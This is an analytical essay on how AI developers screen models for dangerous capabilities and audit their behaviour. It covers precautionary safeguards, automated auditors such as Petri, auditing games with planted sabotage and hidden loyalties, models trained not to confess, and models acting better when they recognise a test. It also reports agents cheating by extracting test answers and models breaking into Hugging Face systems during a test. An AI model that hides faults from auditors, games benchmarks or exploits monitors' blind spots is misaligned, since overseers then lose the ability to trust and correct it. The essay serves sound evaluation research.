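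A clearance also becomes less reliable before a test saturates, because dangerous capabilities become more common as models improve. If a test were as accurate as the screen in the running example, the chance that a cleared model had a dangerous capability would be 0.11% if 2% of all models had it, and about 5% if half did. A developer that keeps an old test because it has never gone wrong may overlook this, since that record comes from models that were probably harmless anyway.

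### Safeguards without confirmation

A developer that can neither rule out nor confirm that a model is dangerous can apply the safeguards anyway. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on the web, as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes this as the company's general practice when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

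Applying safeguards after a doubtful screening result, without waiting for the confirmatory test, makes sense when the probability of danger is above the test-treatment threshold derived earlier. This makes a miss at the screening stage less likely because doubtful results count as positive, but some harmless models end up with safeguards they do not need.

The safeguards can delay training and raise computing costs. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It now also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the doubt about Astra and partly in response to a July incident in which other OpenAI models, during a test, broke into the systems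 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it also acknowledged that limits on the model would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Such work can be valuable. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which only vetted customers can use, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker rated as high severity.

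Precaution costs less once the safeguards exist, because a developer can reuse most of them for later models. The developer then has less reason to pay for an expert assessment that might show the precautions are unnecessary. OpenAI still treats Astra as High in biology on a precautionary basis, more than a year after ChatGPT agent, and notes that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion. Until such studies settle the matter, nobody knows whether the automated tests flagged these models correctly, and the developer has no better information for setting its next threshold.

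Precaution is also harder at higher capability levels. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When the doubt about Astra arose, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused only the work that did not yet meet them. If a developer had to stop all work whenever it could not rule out a danger, it would have a strong incentive to conclude that it had ruled the danger out.

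### Models judged similarly safe

A developer can also avoid a full assessment by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows this. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it doesn't score higher on lightweight benchmarks by more than a negligible margin, and if no known difference in its design or safeguards would raise the risk. The developer may then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise expects.

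OpenAI's framework has a similar shortcut. If a model was below the High level, a smaller or adjusted version of it ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think the new version's capability has increased significantly.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a reasonable way to save expert time, since many releases are cheaper or slightly altered versions of existing models. It also means the developer doesn't have to decide what score is dangerous. But any mistake in the original assessment carries over, because a model that resembles a dangerous one the experts missed will also pass. Small increases in capability can also add up over successive releases, as small losses in effectiveness can over successive non-inferiority trials, unless the developer compares each new model with one that experts have fully assessed.

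A saturated test flags every model under a fixed threshold, but makes every model look equal when the rule compares scores. A much more capable successor to Astra could also score 100% on ExploitBench and count as no more dangerous on that benchmark. The code's other conditions might still catch the difference, but they depend on what the developer already knows or foresees. The comparison is informative only if the benchmark is hard enough that the reference model fails much of it.

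## How much automated audits of AI behaviour miss

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but developers also need to know what it tends to do unasked, such as flattering users or covertly sabotaging its developer's work. An alignment audit is a search for such hidden or unintended behaviour. The auditor usually doesn't know what the fault is, or whether there is one, so no threshold score can determine whether the model has a fault. A miss is a behaviour that the model has but the audit fails to report.

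Experts can audit AI behaviour by hand, but this takes a lot of their time, and Anthropic warns that unassisted people may not keep up as the number of models grows. Anthropic and other developers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors.

### How an automated auditor works

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, is a widely used tool for automated audits. A researcher writes seed instructions, each describing a situation to put the model in (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). In one, the auditor plays a hospital administrator who wants a patient's case reviewed. The files show that the hospital shuts down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the model can switch off the monitoring.

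A language model, the auditor, acts out the scene over many turns. It writes the user's messages, simulates the tools that the tested model calls, and can return to an earlier point to take a different approach. A second language model, the judge, scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. Researchers then sort the conversations by score and read the most suspicious ones.

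Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri is now in its third version, which lets users change the auditor and the tested model separately and connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seed instructions.

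An audit can miss a fault at any of four steps. The seed instructions may not include a situation that brings it out, the auditor may handle the situation badly, the judge may give the conversation a low score, or the person reading the conversation may not recognise the fault. If each step misses 10% of the faults that reach it, the audit finds only about 66% of all faults (own arithmetic).

Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic situations, so the seed instructions for an audit depend on human imagination. When Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as the auditor, it mistook itself for the model under test about 10% of the time. Judge models miss some subtle misbehaviour and flag some harmless behaviour.

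A judge may also refuse to score a conversation. Meridian Labs changed Petri to keep such conversations without a score. A researcher who reads only the highest-scoring conversations would miss them, just as a prenatal programme can overlook women whose blood test gave no result. Anthropic itself says that Petri "is not a substitute for careful human review".

### Planted faults and auditing games

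To measure how much an audit misses, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), three of four teams of human auditors found the model's hidden objective. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99% (own arithmetic).

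An AI agent can repeat a test from the same starting point as often as researchers like, whereas expert auditors are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they have learned the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported how three of its agents performed on tests with planted faults.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective in the game that Marks and colleagues designed | 13% of single runs, 42% with many runs pooled |
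| Evaluation builder | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers name | 88% of runs told altered models from normal ones |
| Red-teaming agent | Find planted behaviours that nobody has described to it | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings. If each run had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent runs would succeed about 43% of the time (own arithmetic). If Anthropic pooled more than four runs, some copies probably found the objective but the combined report omitted it.

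The evaluation builder takes a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic ran it five times on each of ten altered models, and it apparently succeeded in 44 of the 50 runs. Most failures involved a few behaviours that were subtle, such as self-promotion, or hard to provoke.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations at once. It found its seven behaviours by producing many suspicious-looking transcripts, which a person then had to review.

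These results convert to miss rates of 58%, 12% and 30%, but their average of 33% is meaningless because each rate measures something different. The 58% comes from repeated attempts to find one fault in one model, so more runs would make it more precise but show nothing about other faults. The evaluation builder was told what to look for, so the 12% measures how often it wrote a bad test. The 30% is closest to a false negative rate, but it is based on only ten behaviours, so the true rate could be between 7% and 65% (own arithmetic).

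Planted faults also cannot provide a false omission rate, because that depends on prevalence, and nobody knows how many real models have hidden faults.

Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, and acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative. Success rates may therefore be lower than 13% and 42% on a game that its designers have not seen.

### Averages that hide sabotage

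In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's release audit on five versions of an internal Claude model. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but had not trained them to escape detection. The other two were benign. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who plays a similar role in real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

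The researcher classified all five correctly, which coin flips would do one time in 32. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but many other conversations showed milder, erratic misbehaviour, and the summary omitted the sabotage. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

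Averages hide rare faults. If sabotage appears in 1% of conversations and raises their scores from 1 to 10, the average rises by only 0.09 points (own arithmetic). A list of the worst conversations keeps those cases visible, but every model has a worst conversation, so someone still has to judge whether it shows a real fault. The researcher saw warning signs in the benign models too, though he put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%.

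The automated report might do better in a real audit. All five models misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if it had compared them with that model. But these were the easiest saboteurs to catch, since they made no systematic attempt to hide. An auditor that found all three could also still miss up to 63% of such models (own arithmetic).

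### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of planted cases. They altered Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to make 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country.

The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing.

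Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post that, without training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and models trained on demonstrations in response to about 9%. The stronger form of this training, which penalises confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if an LLM judge rated any guess as describing the planted behaviour.

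| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
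| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. The miss rate for the same 14 behaviours depended on how the researchers had planted them, at about 15% for models trained on documents and 69% for models trained on demonstrations. With documents, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. With demonstrations, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs for the overall success rate to be 58% (own arithmetic).

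Detection also depended on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and excessive deference in 41. Petri's overall score was lower partly because its standard seed instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours do. Sheshadri and colleagues also used Petri's first version.

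Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It sometimes tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to chat. It also followed false leads, especially with the honesty tool, which made models appear to have faults they did not have. In some runs, it saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. An evaluator who tests a tool by itself will therefore overestimate how much an agent will find with it.

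Interpretability tools were essential to the investigator in Anthropic's 2025 game, but they helped much less here. The tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. These results are better evidence because they come from 56 models rather than one. But the investigator here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

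Every model in AuditBench has a fault, and the agent knows this, so the benchmark measures only sensitivity. An agent that always submits ten guesses would wrongly report ten faults in a normal model.

### More readers and more false alarms

Since single runs miss so much, an organisation could run several auditors and investigate anything at least one of them reports. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this for audits of computer code. Language models read 260 programs that had passed a set of visible tests. Hidden tests identified 110 of the programs as faulty and the other 150 as correct.

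A single reading by the main auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, because the model tended to overlook the same faults each time. They would have caught 60% if each reading had independently had the same chance of catching each fault (own arithmetic). The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three families of models caught 48.2% of the faults and flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

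The table below applies these rates to the running example of 10,000 cases, of which 200 are faulty (own arithmetic).

| | 8 readings, one model | 20 readings, three families |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 60 | 96 |
| False alarms | 1,568 | 3,528 |
| Faults missed | 140 | 104 |
| False omission rate | 1.67% | 1.62% |

The larger pool finds 36 more faults, with about 55 extra reviews for each. At the earlier prices of $2,000 for a review and $1 million for a miss, the extra reviews are well worth paying for. But an all-clear from 20 readings lowers the risk of a fault hardly more than one from eight, and neither lowers it much below the 2% risk before anyone read the code. The larger pool finds more faults mainly because it flags more programs, faulty or not.

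Some of these misses may be due more to the hidden tests than to the auditors. Of the 110 faulty programs, 57 were not flagged by any reader in the three families. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. This is weak evidence, because Dong did the analysis after seeing the results and one rater was the AI agent that had run the study. The exact rates are unlikely to hold for audits of behaviour, but repeated readings by one model will probably share misses there too.

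Combining two different kinds of checks caught more faults than either check alone. In a test on scientific data, a program that applied documented rules flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and a language model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were independent (own arithmetic). The combination flagged only 2.9% of clean items.

In another test, a program that traced every number in a report to its source caught all 49 reports whose numbers were inconsistent. It caught none of 25 reports in which the results were wrong in the same way throughout. A language model flagged 23 of those 25.

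### What experts and automated readers each overlook

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five language models look for mistakes in 50 bioinformatics tasks that researchers use to test AI agents. Experts had separately reviewed the same tasks and corrected 17. Tu and colleagues divided the corrections into 24 distinct faults.

The best single model identified 13 of the 24 faults, and the worst identified eight. Together, the five models identified 20. For three of the other four faults, at least one model flagged a problem in the right area without pinpointing it. All five missed the last fault, an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio".

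The experts missed things too. In one task, the reference solution discarded two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not marked it as a fault. Tu and colleagues suggest that the person who wrote the solution knew a good reason to leave the samples out and so did not notice the instructions were incomplete. In another task, the experts added a formatting rule that was arguably unnecessary.

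The models' 83% is therefore a share of the faults that experts found, and the experts may have missed some. When Tu and colleagues checked the models' other findings, they identified five more groups of probable faults. If each group is one real fault, the experts found 20 of the 25 faults that the models found, or 80%. Experts and models would then be about equally sensitive.

Ecologists use the overlap between two counts to estimate how many animals both missed. The same method suggests that the experts and the models both missed about one fault here (4 × 5 ÷ 20, where 4 and 5 are the faults only one group found and 20 is the number both found). But the five extra faults are unconfirmed, and the method assumes that the two groups miss faults independently. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, the true number is higher.

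The experts and models complemented each other, and the five models cost less than $15 for all 50 tasks. The models produced 383 findings in total, including duplicates, and people needed just under an hour to sort through the ones that did not match an expert's correction. However, written tasks are easier to check than a model's behaviour because all the evidence is on the page.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

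Results from auditing games are useful only if planted faults are about as hard to find as faults that arise by accident, and planted faults may be easier to find. Researchers train a model until the planted fault appears reliably, and training on documents about the fault seems to leave traces that the right tool can expose. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice the fault.

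The models in AuditBench may also be harder to audit than models with accidental faults, because they were trained not to confess. Accidental faults would not normally come with such training, so a model that picked up a bad habit during ordinary training might admit it when asked.

One response is to plant the same fault in several ways and report each result separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. The method of planting alone moved the miss rate from about 15% to 69%, which makes it hard to defend any single rate for natural faults. These results do allow a fair comparison between two auditors if both examine the same models.

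Automated auditors have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several behaviours described in the company's safety report on Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". This is good evidence that the agents can detect natural faults, but it does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many faults they overlooked.

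Developers could better estimate an automated auditor's miss rate by keeping old models and waiting for users or experts to discover faults in them. They could then count how many of those faults the auditor finds in the old models. The auditor's training data must not describe the faults, which rules out many newer language models. The estimate would also leave out faults that nobody discovered.

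### Shared blind spots

An auditing model may overlook a fault it shares with the model it audits, particularly if one developer made both or trained them on similar text. When Anthropic released Petri, it looked for signs of this by using five models from three developers as both auditors and judges. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models, including itself, lower misbehaviour scores than the other judges did, but agreed with them more closely about other developers' models. Anthropic describes the evidence of such favouritism as slight. In Said and Sani's study, the Gemini judge was also more lenient towards a Gemini model than the GPT-4o judge was.

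In Dong's study, a Claude model wrote the programs. When a more capable model from the same developer audited them eight times, it caught only 3.6% of the faults, compared with 30.0% for the outside model. These figures may be weaker evidence than they first seem, because they count only objections that the auditor considered serious enough to block the program.

When Dong counted every objection, the model from the same developer caught 59.1% of the faults and the outside model caught 34.5%. The same-developer model had flagged many of these faults but rated them as minor. It also flagged more of the correct programs, 34.0% compared with 19.3%. The two models ran with different sampling settings, so the experiment cannot show whether a shared developer made any difference.

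Using auditor models from several developers is still sensible, since the models that Tu and colleagues tested found many more faults together than any one did alone. Combining them can't remove blind spots that all language models share, and neither can transferring Petri to a nonprofit, although the transfer reduces the developer's conflict of interest. A human reader or a mechanical check is more likely than another language model to fail on different cases.

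### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better during it than in ordinary use, causing the audit to miss faults. Most auditing games reveal little about this danger, because the planted faults do not depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. Treutlein and colleagues suggest future work on saboteurs that can recognise a test.

The usual response to models recognising tests is to make audits more like real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote unrealistic situations and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the tested model sees them. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in cases where Claude models stated that they were in a test. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

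Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the researchers made the audits more realistic. The researchers read the conversations and found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it was now less conspicuous, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the models behaved better. A realistic audit may therefore need more conversations to find the same fault.

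In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. Their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. Petri's third version has an optional component that takes a similar approach.

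The unchanged rate is mildly reassuring, since cheating should have increased if models had been holding back only because the earlier audits looked artificial. But most of the audits could still be told apart from real use, so the models may have kept holding back. Developers could investigate this by comparing how often a model cheats in audits and on similar tasks in records of ordinary use. This would work only for faults common enough to appear in those records, and someone would have to review the records to find them.

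## Will automated screens displace expert audits of AI systems?

Automated audits could displace experts without matching their performance. These audits still miss many faults, but a developer with a release date to meet may decide that a quick, cheap audit is good enough. How likely experts are to be displaced depends partly on what counts as displacement.

### What counts as displacement

Displacement could mean that experts spend fewer hours on each model, that they audit a smaller share of released models, or that developers release models with no expert verdict. Any of these can happen without the others. If a developer releases four times as many models while its experts double their total auditing hours, the average expert time per model falls by half.

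A verdict counts as an expert's only if the expert examined the model's behaviour or the evidence behind the scores, and was free to disagree with the scores. A sign-off is not enough, because someone signs off nearly every release. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group clears a model on its automated scores alone, people make the decision, but none of them needs to have examined the model.

A developer could replace its internal testers with software while letting in more outside auditors, or do the reverse. Internal experts can study a model from early in its training, but their employer decides what the public learns. Outsiders have usually seen much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and more than 30 others, reports that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

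Evaluators can audit fewer models without reducing scrutiny. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR spent a month assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, but did not audit every model at release.

### Too many models for too few auditors

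The case for displacement is that developers produce models faster than people can audit them, automated audits cost far less, and automated detection is improving, so developers will rely on it.

Auditors are scarce. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Palisade Research, which tests models, says outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

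METR recently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks of expert time for one question about one company. At this rate, a team of six could answer about ten such questions a year (own arithmetic).

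Ten audits a year might be enough for the most capable models, but developers also have earlier versions, variants for particular customers and internal models with wider permissions. Even an unchanged model can become riskier when its developer connects a new tool or relaxes a filter, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "configuration drift". People cannot re-examine a system after every change, so automated checks will almost certainly do this instead.

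At least for the largest developers, shortages of time and skilled people are stronger reasons to automate audits than cost is. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, calculated that 0.05% of a leading company's capital spending on such AI would be $10 million to $50 million. Even the low end of that range would cover ten audits at $1 million each.

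### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do work that safety researchers normally do. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available language models. These included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

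Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

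It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri audits, the retrained models misbehaved less than the originals in almost every comparison.

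Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But Chen and colleagues warn that this was not a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it was.

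Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' methods. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which means the human proposal must have closed about two thirds of the gap (own arithmetic).

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The relative difference in cost per failure was smaller because the agents worked for longer. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, excluding training hardware. If all 28 researchers had used their full eight hours, they would have cost about $4,800 per failure (own arithmetic).

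The study is good evidence that agents can repair known failures when a benchmark shows whether the repair has worked. It is much weaker evidence about audits, which must also find failures that nobody has described. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. Experts would then still have plenty to do, but they would spend less of their time designing repairs.

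Automated repair can also make an automated audit less informative. In a further experiment, the agents used Petri's scores as the target to improve. A good score after such training could mean that the model behaves better in general, or only in the situations Petri creates. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that automates both repair and auditing therefore has to keep some tests out of the repair process, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiment.

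The agents sometimes tried to cheat, for example by extracting the answers to a test. An AI monitor searched about 1,600 of their transcripts and found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because such plans tend to appear in the model's reasoning. But the monitor's miss rate is unknown. If people read a random 300 of the cleared transcripts and found no cheating, they could conclude that at most about 1% of the cleared transcripts, or 16, contained a missed attempt (own arithmetic).

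Faster repairs could also make managers want to shorten expert audits. In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. If developers can retrain a model in days, an expert audit that takes weeks will be the slowest step before release.

### Whether developers will rely on automated audits

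Automated detection is probably improving, but the evidence is limited. Researchers have changed the planted faults, the tools and the auditing models from one test to the next, so the published success rates do not form a trend.

Even if detection improves, developers could use it to support experts instead of replacing them. The history of outside testing gives some reason to doubt that they will. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the tests its Preparedness Framework requires. If the company were short of time, it could skip these evaluations without breaking its own procedure.

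Given these premises, experts will very likely spend fewer hours per model, because the number of models and variants can grow much faster than the number of experts. Many minor variants will probably get no expert attention. The premises give less reason to expect that developers will release their most capable models without an expert verdict, since those models are few and the largest developers can afford audits.

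### Why experts may still be needed

People measure a screen's accuracy against experts' verdicts, so a developer that stopped collecting those verdicts would not know whether its screen had become worse. Experts may have only a small role in checking single conversations, where reviewing a sample is enough to validate a screen. They still have a large role in auditing whole models, because developers release too few models to sample.

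A screen may also not cover new kinds of failure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as July's breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. But a human expert who saw only the finished model would have missed it too. The paper's argument is therefore a reason to give auditors access during development, which automated monitors could also use.

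People have a clearer advantage when the evidence is not in any file. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that outside researchers need to interview employees, who can point out what the researchers have overlooked. An AI agent could conduct an interview, but employees may be less willing to confide in software that their employer can monitor.

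A third objection to displacement is that a developer that tests itself lacks independence, however accurate the tests are. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. But independence depends on who controls the audit and the money, not on how much of the work people do by hand. An outside body could run automated tests and publish the results without the developer's permission. Human auditors who need the developer's goodwill may be less independent than such a body. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators had admitted being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

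The independence objection is therefore a good argument for using outside auditors but a poor one for having experts do the audits. The need for reference verdicts and interviews is a better reason to keep people involved.

### Ten reassuring papers with one shared mistake

Errors in automated assessments may also reinforce each other. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that if AI agents did most of the research into whether the next model is safe, they could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without any of them intending to deceive anyone.

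The difficulty comes from tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. Examples include deciding what a laboratory result implies about a model's behaviour in real use, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten depend on one mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent results.

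Favourable papers can be much weaker evidence against scheming if they share a theory that might be wrong. Suppose the model is initially equally likely to be scheming or not, and each favourable paper is twice as likely to appear if it is not. Ten independent papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then produce results as favourable as one that is not scheming, the probability is about 9%, or more than 90 times as high (own arithmetic).

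Human researchers also share theories and biases, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors could be harder to find. Developers train models to win human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people overlook. Copies of one model share the same training and are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Models can also make mistakes that no person would expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

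This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and nobody knows how strongly the errors of future AI researchers will be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Chen and colleagues respond to the paper by limiting their agents to problems where a benchmark score, instead of a fallible person's judgement, shows whether a method works. This precaution is sensible for repairing known faults, but it helps less with the final judgement about whether a model is safe, because no benchmark measures safety directly.

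Keeping an expert in the process would solve the problem only if the expert examined some of the original evidence and questioned the assumptions behind it, rather than just reading an AI-written summary. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well people can do this by having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI agents, tries to find them. This would measure the reviewers' miss rate with planted cases, as auditing games do for automated auditors.

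### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading developers have recently moved towards more expert work. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to employees'.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that METR had begun receiving such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical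 and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what outside experts can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. After an earlier review of the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Automated tests can supply evidence on such disagreements, but someone has to decide what the threshold means and whether the evidence meets it.

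METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may be right, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

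OpenAI's programme is narrower so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for models that covertly work against their developer, and check whether safeguards would detect them |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
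| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

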